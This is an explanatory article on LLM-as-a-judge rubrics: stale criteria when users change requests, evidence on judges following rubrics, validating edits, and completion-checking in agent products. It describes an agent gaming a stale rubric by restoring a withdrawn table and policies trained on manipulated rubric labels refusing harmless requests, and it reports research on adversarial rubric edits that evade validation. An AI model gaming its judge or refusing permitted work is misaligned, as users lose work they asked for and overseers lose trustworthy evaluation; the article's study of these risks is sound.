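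Neither experiment tested whether people's criteria change with use, but a third, with six volunteers, let people move freely between the screens. After first writing and applying a rubric, they revised it an average of 1.9 times before they were satisfied. One participant found that the judge was marking grammar under "organization" and narrowed the criterion to structure, which looks like better wording for a standard the participant already held. Another said that using a new rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but that thinking about the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two". Six people without a comparison group can't establish how often criteria change, but the complaint matters because a user in the middle of a task is unlikely to want to maintain the judge's rubric as well.

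Criteria may settle sooner if they are derived from the outputs from the start. Attune, the system in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), compares records such as student essays or patient notes in pairs and derives criteria from the differences. Eight experts then checked the criteria. Five added one or two; an emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age because blood loss is more serious in children. Five deleted between one and three, and the experts rarely returned to the list afterwards. In an earlier study, 12 practitioners using an ordinary prompt-based tool kept discovering criteria as they worked, but the comparison is loose because the people and some of the tasks differed. Attune also lacked a way to edit a criterion's definition, and several experts tried deleting criteria and adding them back with new definitions. Their criteria were probably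 less settled than the counts suggest.

Sometimes a rubric needs revising because it was wrong from the start. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 software bugs from the bug reports and the known fixes. Developers edited 44 of them. They deleted material from 39 rubrics and added material to only 3, so a developer who only looked for missing criteria would have overlooked most of the problems. Many of the deleted criteria required things that a correct fix doesn't need, such as keeping changes minimal, and ten rubrics were too closely tied to the known fix. An LLM judge accepted 66% of valid fixes with the drafts and 93% with the edited versions. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.38 to 0.57, but part of that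 rise comes from the human raters using the edited rubrics too.

People can also grade inconsistently without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher saw one human-written idea in both rounds. The two overall ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the weights researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. Zhang, Wang and Chen call this drift, but inconsistent grading against a fixed standard would produce similar results.

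They also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that. Correcting for each person's shift changed the difference to −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45), so the tuning had no detectable benefit, although a modest one remains possible. A single changed grade is weak evidence that a criterion needs editing, but the evidence is much stronger when the change comes with a reason, as in the proper-noun case.

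### When the request changes and the rubric doesn't

The people in these studies could see their criteria and had a reason to edit them. A user who changes a request halfway through a task tells the agent, but can't edit the judge's rubric and may never have seen it. The developer who wrote the rubric can edit it, but probably isn't following the conversation and so won't know about the change.

Suppose a user asks for a two-page report in a formal tone, with a table of competitors and current figures. The rubric gives the length a weight of 2, the tone 1, the table 3 and the figures 4. The user then withdraws the table and asks for a methods section, which should also have a weight of 3. Three drafts all meet the requirements for length, tone and figures. Draft A also has the table, draft B has the methods section instead, and draft C has both.

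| Rubric | Draft A (table) | Draft B (methods) | Draft C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Methods section in place of the table | 7/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Old rubric plus methods section | 10/13 | 10/13 | 13/13 |
| Old rubric minus the table | 7/7 | 7/7 | 7/7 |

The old rubric gives a higher score to the draft that ignored the user, and replacing the table criterion with the methods criterion reverses the result. Adding the new criterion without removing the old one gives A and B the same score, about 0.77. Removing the old criterion without adding the new one also produces a tie, as it did with the pricing section.

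The tie between A and B under the longer rubric depends on the weights. Let $K$ be the total weight of the requirements that both drafts meet, $w$ the weight of the withdrawn requirement and $v$ the weight of the new one. Then

$$S_B - S_A = \frac{(K+v) - (K+w)}{K+w+v} = \frac{v-w}{K+w+v}$$

Here $K = 7$ and $v = w = 3$, so the difference is zero. If the methods section had a weight of 2, draft A would score higher, 10/12 to 9/12. Appending a criterion ranks the two drafts correctly only if the new requirement outweighs the withdrawn one.

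Draft C gets full marks from the longer rubric because it includes the table the user withdrew, so an agent with draft B could raise its score by putting the table back. A program that added criteria for every new message without rechecking the old ones would produce such a rubric.

The corrected rubric gives B and C equal scores, so if the user wants the competitor table removed, the rubric also needs a criterion for that. Adding "has no competitor table" with a weight of 3 gives B 13/13, C 10/13 and A 7/13. All these figures assume that the judge applies the unchanged criteria exactly as before, which isn't guaranteed after an edit.

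### Whether a general criterion avoids the problem

A developer could avoid this editing by giving the judge a single criterion, "the report does what the user wants". This criterion never goes out of date, but the judge then has to infer every requirement the rubric used to state, including a methods section, no table, and the page limit.

Judges are much less accurate when they have to supply the criteria themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Some judges had no rubric, some wrote one from the request, and some received one that human annotators had written from the request. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 40% of the time without a rubric. Systems built to write their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human-written rubrics added 27 percentage points.

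The scores are low partly because the pairs were chosen to be difficult. In many of them the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains how a judge can do worse than chance. The models are also less capable than the best current ones. But the gap between the two kinds of rubric comes from the same pairs, and much of it concerns requirements that the request only implies. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, should include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them.

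Szymanski and colleagues saw a similar difference in the criteria themselves. For a breakfast recommendation, a dietitian specified cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A language model's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that query-specific rubrics written by humans help LLM judges more than coarser rubrics or none, and that rubrics written by models tend to be generic and under-specified.

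*RubricBench* is also evidence against the strongest reading of criteria drift. Its annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the responses being compared, though reviewers later checked some rubrics against other responses. The rubrics still made the judges considerably more accurate. People can evidently write down much of what matters in advance, at least when the request stays the same.

A changing request makes the judge's job even harder. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares against a method in which the judge writes four to seven yes-or-no questions from a single user message. If that message were the opening request, the questions would be out of date once the user's objective changed.

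Adding the general criterion to the old rubric helps only if the judge applies it correctly and it has enough weight. Suppose its weight is $g$ and the judge correctly decides that draft B meets it and draft A doesn't. Draft A then scores $10/(10+g)$ and draft B scores $(7+g)/(10+g)$, so B wins only if $g$ is greater than 3, the weight of the stale table criterion. If the user had withdrawn several requirements, $g$ would have to exceed their combined weight. But a very large $g$ would make the specific criteria almost irrelevant.

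Whether specific criteria are worth the risk depends on how often they go stale. Suppose a judge with a specific rubric is right with probability $a$ when the rubric is current and $b$ when it is stale, while a judge with only the general criterion is right with probability $c$. If a share $p$ of judgments use a stale rubric, the specific rubric does better when

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{a-c}{a-b}$$

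The *RubricBench* results suggest roughly $a = 0.85$ and $c = 0.58$. Even if a stale rubric always led to the wrong verdict ($b = 0$), using a specific rubric would be more accurate than judging without one as long as fewer than about 32% of judgments used a stale rubric. If a stronger judge reached 80% without a specific rubric and $a$ stayed the same, that limit would fall to about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, since they come from unusually hard pairs with unchanging requests, but they suggest that stronger judges have less to gain from a detailed rubric that nobody updates.

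Developers can also write a criterion that refers to the conversation, such as "the report contains the sections the user most recently asked for". This stays correct when the user swaps the table for a methods section, and it gives the judge more guidance than "does what the user wants". The judge still has to find the relevant messages and interpret them correctly.

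## What happens when a judge's criteria are edited

Suppose a user drops the pricing section, so a developer adds "has no pricing section" to the judge's checklist. For the edit to help without doing harm, the judge must apply the new criterion and keep applying the others as before. Recent models apply new criteria fairly well, but it is harder to rule out changes in how they apply the others.

### Whether judges follow stated criteria

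A judge can give plausible scores without following its instructions, because it has learned a general sense of good writing from training. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested for this by varying how much detail they gave the judge. In the shortest prompt, they asked only for a quality rating from 1 to 5. In the second, they named a criterion, such as logicality, and in the third they also defined it and described what earns each score. For comparison, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, which requires no prompt about quality. The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings, averaged over eight datasets, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

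| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo, and perplexity beat every prompt for Mistral. This doesn't show that judges ignore rubrics, because people and language models already largely agree on many of the criteria, such as fluency, and a definition adds little when a judge already shares the human standard. Definitions helped more when the standard was less obvious. The correlation rose from 0.19 with the generic prompt to 0.34 with the full rubric on one set of creative stories, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for harmlessness. "No pricing section" is one of the less obvious criteria, since a general sense of quality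 wouldn't lead a judge to it. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and Murugadoss and colleagues left to future work instructions that contradict a judge's own preferences.

Newer judges follow their checklists closely, even when the checklists are bad. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judges grade reports on security problems in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. With a hand-written checklist, three Claude 5.5 models passed between 96% and 100% of the correct reports. With a checklist written by a model, the same judges passed at most 4%, mostly because the checklist required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. A judge that follows its checklist this closely will apply the new criterion about pricing, but it would have applied the outdated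 one just as strictly if the checklist hadn't been edited.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges and found that the choice of model caused more variation than the prompt or the rating scale. This seems to conflict with the findings of Asgari and colleagues, who changed what a report had to contain. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated sentiment and toxicity and checked answers to questions, so the prompts presumably varied the presentation more than the standard itself. In the accuracy task, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, which is encouraging for anyone relying on a recent judge.

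When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the criterion, verdicts flipped at low rates. This now looks more like a weakness of the small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. A second test in the paper kept the criterion fixed and swapped a response written to satisfy it for one written to violate it, and the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Since the judge often missed a change in the response, it can't be expected to track a change in the criterion.

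Even a capable judge has to improvise when criteria conflict and the rubric doesn't settle the conflict. Suppose the user adds a requirement for a methods section and also wants the report cut to one page. One draft has the section but runs over a page, and another fits on one page but lacks the section. Without weights or priorities, the rubric doesn't favor either draft. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges an explicit rule for such cases: declare a winner only if one response is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When the judges received the verdict on each criterion, reasoning models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. Six models without reasoning broke it in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever they picked the same response in both presentation orders, it was the one that won on more criteria, even though the prompt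 banned majority voting.

The task is harder when judges have to read real text. On pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open-weight reasoning judge did so in 25 of 29. Some of these judges may have followed the rule but reached the wrong verdict because they scored the individual criteria differently from the raters. Either way, a developer who adds a criterion should give it a weight or a priority, since the judge will otherwise apply an unstated one.

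### Reward models that take principles as input

Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything, a reward model that ranks responses by a written principle. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for testing. During training, the model earned a reward for ranking responses as a panel of four language models had ranked them under the same principle.

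The best evidence that it follows a principle against a reward model's usual taste comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard cases pair a short correct answer with a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. Yu and colleagues supplied a principle that put accuracy ahead of style and length:

| Model | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (conventional reward model) | 89.3% | 52.6% |
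| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (RewardAnything before training) | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| RewardAnything | 89.4% | 84.4% |

The conventional model does as well as RewardAnything until style and correctness conflict, when its accuracy falls almost to chance. Still, nearly every developer would endorse the principle "prefer the correct answer". Yu and colleagues tested more varied principles on their own benchmark, RABench, where RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly and GPT-4.1 ranked 82.5%. A version of RewardAnything trained and run without principles scored 67.4%, so the model does use them. GPT-4.1's score may be inflated because it belonged to the panel that set the reference rankings, although two human annotators had to approve each ranking. PrincipleBench, a smaller benchmark from *RLBFF* (2025), avoids this problem. It consists of 487 samples on which three human annotators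 agreed, and a model that compares responses gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders.

These models need someone to supply the principle. In DeepSeek's work on generalist reward models, the model instead writes several principles for a prompt and selects among them. Yu and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully account for two people who want different things from the same prompt. Nor does it account for one user who wants different things at different times, unless the model sees the later messages. A 2026 successor, *AdaPRA*, judges long agent runs and the files they produce, and can revise the rubrics it receives. It could therefore update an outdated rubric without waiting for a developer, but it could also add requirements nobody asked for.

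### Edits that pass validation and still change verdicts

Developers usually test a reworded rubric on a benchmark with human preferences and keep it if the judge agrees with people as often as before. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show how this test can fail. Their study also appeared at a conference as *When Rubrics Backfire*. Let $A_D(R)$ be the share of pairs in dataset $D$ on which a judge with rubric $R$ agrees with the human label. An edit from $R$ to $R'$ causes *rubric-induced preference drift* if

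$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \geq A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau$ a margin that separates real harm from noise. The benchmark is the data on which the developer tests the rubric, and the target is the different kind of data on which the judge will actually work.

The conference abstract calls such edits "criterion-preserving", but the definition includes no test of whether the criterion is preserved. In practice, an edit qualifies if the rubric is still about helpfulness or harmlessness and the change looks like a sensible refinement. One original rubric listed depth and level of detail as signs of a helpful answer. Under the edited version, the judge was supposed to favour directness and penalize unrequested context. Asked what a startup founder might say at a party, one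 assistant gave a single introduction and another gave two with a comment on tone. People preferred the second answer, and so did the judge until the edit. It is debatable whether that edit preserved the criterion, but in blind comparisons both people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pairs per dataset with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Guessing would give 50%.

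| Target data | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after tuning for the benchmark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

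The edited rubric lowered accuracy on RMB by 27.9 points but produced a small gain on the benchmark, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have welcomed the edit. The same rubric lowered accuracy on RMB by about 20 points when Gemma 3 27B or DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

However, these edits came from a search designed to lower target accuracy. The last column is closer to ordinary practice, and the changes there ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. Ding and colleagues also generated up to 30 candidate rewrites without any feedback on performance, then chose the one with the lowest target accuracy. The chosen rewrites lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, so a typical one would probably do less damage. The 27.9-point figure shows how much a benchmark can miss, but it is weak evidence of what an average edit does.

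Ding and colleagues then used the judge to label 20,000 pairs per dataset and trained small models on the preferred answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared policies trained on the edited rubric's labels with those trained on the original's. On target prompts, the edited-rubric policies won about 40% of comparisons for helpfulness and 42% for harmlessness. They also lost on benchmark prompts after training on benchmark data alone, winning 43% for helpfulness and 34% for harmlessness, even though the judge's benchmark accuracy had held up. One policy learned to give one-word answers where a short explanation was appropriate, and others refused harmless requests. DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics, but separate reward models gave similar results.

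Two obvious safeguards helped only a little. Showing the judge a few correctly labelled examples reduced the 27.9-point loss to 25.3 points, and a vote among three judges reduced it to 25.7. A third, requiring good results on a second benchmark, roughly halved the loss on real-world questions but made no difference on RMB. More validation data doesn't help much if it resembles the wrong task. When a user changes their mind, drafts graded under the old request have this problem.

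### Comparing scores from before and after an edit

Suppose the agent's first draft scores 1.00, the developer corrects the rubric, and the next draft also scores 1.00. It looks as if nothing has changed. Let $S$ be the old scoring rule, $S'$ the new one, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the two drafts. The difference between the scores has two parts:

$$S'(d_2) - S(d_1) = \big[S'(d_2) - S'(d_1)\big] + \big[S'(d_1) - S(d_1)\big]$$

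The first bracket is the improvement in the work under the new standard, and the second is the effect of changing the standard. In the earlier example, where the user asked for a methods section instead of a competitor table, the draft with the table scored 10/10 under the old rubric and 7/10 under the corrected one. The draft with the methods section scored 10/10 under the corrected rubric. The work therefore improved by 3 points, but the rubric change lowered the score by the same amount, so neither effect is visible unless the first draft is rescored.

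A formula can sometimes replace the rescoring. If the developer adds a criterion of weight $v$ that every draft meets, and the old weights sum to $W$, then each score changes from $S$ to $(WS + v)/(W + v)$, and the ranking stays the same. No formula can convert the old scores after the swap, because two drafts with the same old score can need different new ones. The draft with the table and the draft with both sections each scored 10/10 before the edit, but afterwards the first scored 7/10 and the second still scored 10/10.

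Small changes in wording can also change scores, even when the criteria stay the same. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed a list of valid scores from a judging prompt, and about 30% of scores moved by one point. In 439 of 495 cases judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the edit didn't change whether the score agreed with the human score, so the effect on accuracy was modest. But a team could easily mistake a one-point rise caused by such an edit for progress.

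Replacing the model behind the judge has a similar effect even if the prompt stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. They distinguish a shift of the whole scale, a change in how items rank, and a loss of resolution, in which the judge stops telling items apart.

| Replacement | Change in mean score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
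|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not clearly different from zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a shift in scale, which a team can correct by recalibrating. More than a third of Qwen's top proposals also changed. Some of that is ordinary noise from repeated scoring, but recalibrating can't restore the old selection. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so a developer who read only the comments would have missed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear at all on code reviews.

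A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax models. The only single-step upgrade that brought a robust gain was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

### Maintaining a judging prompt

Developers can manage these risks much as they manage changes to software. They first save each version of the criteria together with everything else that affects a score: the weights, the scoring rule, the prompt template, and the judge model and its settings. They record which user message prompted the edit and attach the version number to every score. Anyone comparing two scores can then check whether they came from the same version, and developers can restore the old criteria if the user goes back to the old request.

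The team also needs drafts that people have labelled pass or fail. The method of Asgari and colleagues needs only one such label per draft, and they used between 36 and 48 labelled outputs for each of their three tasks. When the request changes, some labels need to change too. A good draft with a pricing section used to pass and now fails, whereas a draft with the wrong revenue fails under both requests. Keeping both sets of labels lets the team check that the edit changed the right verdicts and no others. The team also needs to label new drafts that nobody could have written under the old request, such as ones with a methods section.

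The developer then runs the old and new prompts on the same drafts and compares the verdicts one by one, because totals can hide changes. If each version is right on 36 of 40 drafts, the edit may have changed no verdicts, or it may have fixed four and broken four others. Asgari and colleagues recommend tracking the share of good drafts that pass and the share of flawed drafts that fail. One of their rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports but would have had 89% accuracy on a test set in which nine reports in ten were flawed.

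For numerical scores, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, offer a suitable test. They designed it to find out whether typos or changes of format weaken a reward model's preference for the better response, but the comparison works for prompt edits as well. For each case $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the old result minus the new one. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation:

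$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}$$

A program checks whether the effect could be chance by repeatedly flipping the signs of the differences at random and counting how often the resulting effect is at least as large as the observed one. Zang and colleagues reject a model only if the effect is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user has chosen. For a prompt edit, the test should cover only cases whose correct result stays the same, since results in the other cases are supposed to change.

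A small test set can miss an error introduced by an edit. Suppose an edit makes the judge wrongly fail 5% of good drafts. With 20 good drafts in the test set, the chance that the judge passes all of them and the error goes unnoticed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 59 good drafts.

When a verdict changes for the worse, the developer has to find the criterion responsible. Asgari and colleagues have a method for checklists in which a draft must meet every criterion to pass. They divide responsibility for each failed draft equally among the criteria it failed, so if a draft fails two criteria, each gets a half. A criterion's shares from flawed drafts add up to its credit for catching problems, and its shares from good drafts add up to its blame for false failures. With up-to-date labels, this method exposes stale criteria. If the user no longer wants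 a pricing section, for example, "Has a section on pricing" would get a share of the blame for every good draft that leaves it out.

Unedited criteria need checking as well. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria it assesses at the same time, even when the response stays the same. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results to keep an impression formed on one criterion from affecting the verdict on the next.

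Asgari and colleagues had a model review edited rubrics for gaps and ambiguities without human labels. The model kept adding requirements of its own, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. It also deleted useful criteria. Of the 186 it removed, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct report. Letting the model delete criteria but not add or reword them was safe in these tests. The researchers also tried a gate that used the credit and blame figures to accept or reject each revision and protected criteria learned from human labels. The gate kept 9 of 10 deteriorating rubrics within five points of their original quality.

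Once the new version passes, the developer rescores any earlier work that will be compared with later work. The same applies when the judge model changes. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before relying on its scores. If only the scale has shifted, the developer can recalibrate. If the ranking of the examples has changed, the developer has to rescore. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the new judge for that task.

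### What this costs when goals change within minutes

All of this is practical for a judging prompt that a company revises every few months. Suppose a test set has 59 good drafts and 41 flawed ones, and each draft needs one call for each of five criteria. Running both versions of the prompt takes 1,000 calls, which a program can make in parallel. Labeling takes more effort, since a person who spends two minutes per draft needs over three hours to grade the set and may have to regrade much of it for the new requirement. Liu and colleagues count long-term maintenance among the practical burdens of reward models, and note that models that write out a critique usually take longer to respond.

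A user revising a report may change their mind three times in three hours. Nobody can label a hundred drafts for a requirement that might last ten minutes, and the agent can't wait for the result. But the developer can put the template, the scoring rule and the judge model through the full procedure before release, because they stay the same from one user to the next. The test set should include typical changes, such as a withdrawn section or a replaced number, with drafts that follow the change and drafts that ignore it.

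During the task, a program can edit only the affected criterion, save the result as a new version and rescore the drafts still under consideration. If the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, rescoring three drafts on five criteria takes 15 calls. As long as the judge's settings haven't changed, the program can keep the old verdicts on the other four criteria and rerun only the edited one, which takes three calls. If one draft follows the user's change and another ignores it, the program can also check that the first now scores higher.

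These quick checks would catch the mistake if someone had deleted the pricing criterion without adding its opposite, because the two drafts would tie. But they would miss it if the user had only wanted a shorter pricing section. A program that misreads the message like this will also misjudge which draft follows it, so the wrong criterion will pass.

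## Completion conditions and rubrics in working agents

Several current products let users give a judge their own criteria and replace them partway through a task. The judge checks the agent's work, and the agent continues until the work passes or the program stops it. Anthropic offers the `/goal` command in Claude Code, its coding agent, and Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. OpenAI offers Goals in Codex, its coding agent, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers RubricMiddleware. All four store the criteria separately from the chat, so telling the agent in the chat to drop the pricing section doesn't by itself change the criteria.

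### What the user writes and what the judge reads

| Product | The user writes | The judge reads | Can the judge open files or run tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | A condition | The condition and the conversation | No |
| Outcomes | A description for the agent and a rubric for the grader | The rubric and the finished work | Yes |
| Codex Goals | A goal | No separate judge; the agent checks its own work | Yes |
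| RubricMiddleware | A request and a rubric | The rubric and the conversation | Only with tools the developer supplies |

In Claude Code, the condition is also the agent's first instruction. After each turn, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small model, which decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet, and gives a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude uses the reason as guidance and keeps working. Otherwise, the program clears the goal. The small model can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works because the test results appear in the conversation. For the company report, Claude would have to display the draft before the small model could check its sections.

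Outcomes separates the agent's instructions from the grader's. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes*, an Anthropic guide, that the platform starts a new grader after every draft, with the same model and tools as the agent. If a draft fails any criterion, the agent receives the grader's explanation and revises again. The default limit is three iterations, and the maximum is 20.

OpenAI describes no separate judge for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex compares it with evidence such as test results. An outside analysis of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, reproduces the prompt for this check, which instructs the agent to treat completion as unproven and to derive concrete requirements from the goal. The agent can mark the goal complete, or mark it blocked once the same obstacle has come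 up in at least three consecutive turns. Otherwise, Codex starts another turn as soon as the conversation is idle and no user message is waiting.

RubricMiddleware calls its grader whenever the agent would otherwise finish. According to LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the grader marks each criterion as passed or explains what is missing, and the agent revises its work. By default, the loop ends after the third check, so the agent gets at most two revisions. The grader can also report that the rubric is impossible to apply. According to LangChain's *RubricMiddleware*, if the work never passes, the component leaves the agent's last answer unchanged, so an application that doesn't check the final status could present a rejected draft as finished.

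### One run from first draft to acceptance

Nowicki and Bhat print a complete run of Outcomes in which the agent writes a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The description lists seven topics, and the rubric sets a standard for each. Where the description asks for "named-operator economics", the rubric requires a charging company's net income or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing on the US regulator's website. The grader also has to open every cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim.

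The first draft met the standard for five topics, but it gave no figure for demand charges, which are fees for drawing a lot of power at once, and it cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The second draft gave $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader rejected the document because it was a press release. The third draft cited EVgo's annual report and passed. The whole run took 13 minutes.

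As Nowicki and Bhat point out, the description alone would have allowed the press release. In its final verdict, however, the grader seems to have passed a brief that broke two of its rules, even though it could open the source. The quotation meant to support EVgo's loss is only a table heading and contains no loss figure. The cited report also covers 2024, and by the time of the run in May 2026, EVgo would normally have filed its report for 2025.

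Anthropic's own figures suggest that the loop helps overall. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks, task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the models or the success rates without Outcomes, and it mentions no test in which the goal changed. Neither OpenAI's guide to Goals, which describes an attempt to reproduce a finance paper, nor LangChain's guide to grading rubrics gives a success rate.

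### Changing the criteria during a task

| Product | How the user changes the criteria | Does a chat message reach the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | Set a new condition, or clear the old one | Yes, as part of the conversation |
| Outcomes | Interrupt the work and define a new outcome | No (inferred) |
| Codex Goals | Edit, pause or clear the goal | Yes, because the agent is the judge |
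| RubricMiddleware | Pass a new rubric with the next request | Yes, as part of the conversation |

A Claude Code session holds one goal at a time, and a new condition replaces the old one. A user who types only "the report has a methods section" would lose the two-page limit as a completion criterion, unless the small model picked it up from the conversation. Anthropic documents a command for clearing a goal but none for pausing or editing one.

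Anthropic documents no way to edit a rubric in Outcomes while the grader is using it. Instead, the developer sends an interrupt, which ends the current evaluation with the result "interrupted", and then defines a new outcome. Since the agent reads the description and the grader reads the rubric, the developer usually has to change both. Nowicki and Bhat recommend making the rubric more specific than the task, so changing one phrase in the description can affect several lines of the rubric. For example, if the user no longer wanted figures for a named charging company, the developer would also have to remove the requirement to cite the regulator's website.

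Codex has the most controls. Its desktop app has buttons to pause, resume, edit or clear a goal, as OpenAI's *Codex app commands* lists, and interrupting the agent also pauses the goal. In the terminal version, a user can queue a command while the agent is busy, but it runs only after the current turn ends, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. When the user edits the goal, Codex tells the agent that the new objective supersedes the old one and that it should avoid continuing work that served only the old one. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* reproduces this message.

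If the developer has turned on saved conversations, RubricMiddleware applies the same rubric to every later request in a conversation until the application passes a new one. Deep Agents Code, a LangChain program that also uses rubrics, has a safer option for people who change direction often. LangChain documents a rubric there that applies only to the next task, and a command to clear the active rubric. The program's agent can also look up the current criteria and their source, using a function described in LangChain's *get_rubric*.

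### When the user changes the request only in chat

Suppose the stored criteria require a pricing section, and the user tells the agent in an ordinary message to drop it. None of the three makers documents this exact case, so much of what follows is inference from how the products work.

In Claude Code, the small model can read the user's message, but it still has to judge whether the old condition holds. It might treat the condition as amended and accept the draft. It might instead report that the pricing section is missing, and Claude would receive that as guidance right after the user had asked for the opposite. It could also judge the condition impossible because the user has ruled out something the condition requires, which would clear the whole goal, including the requirements the user still wanted. If Claude keeps explaining why it won't restore the section and uses no tools for several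 turns, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. The old goal stays set, though, and evaluation resumes after the next message.

In Outcomes, the message reaches the agent but apparently not the grader, which Nowicki and Bhat describe as starting with only the rubric and the work. The grader will keep reporting that the pricing section is missing until the agent puts it back or runs out of attempts. Outcomes does have a "failed" result for cases in which the description and the rubric contradict each other. But in Nowicki and Bhat's example, the description asks for a reply in the chat and the rubric grades a file, so the grader can detect that the file doesn't exist, whereas a report without a pricing section just looks unfinished.

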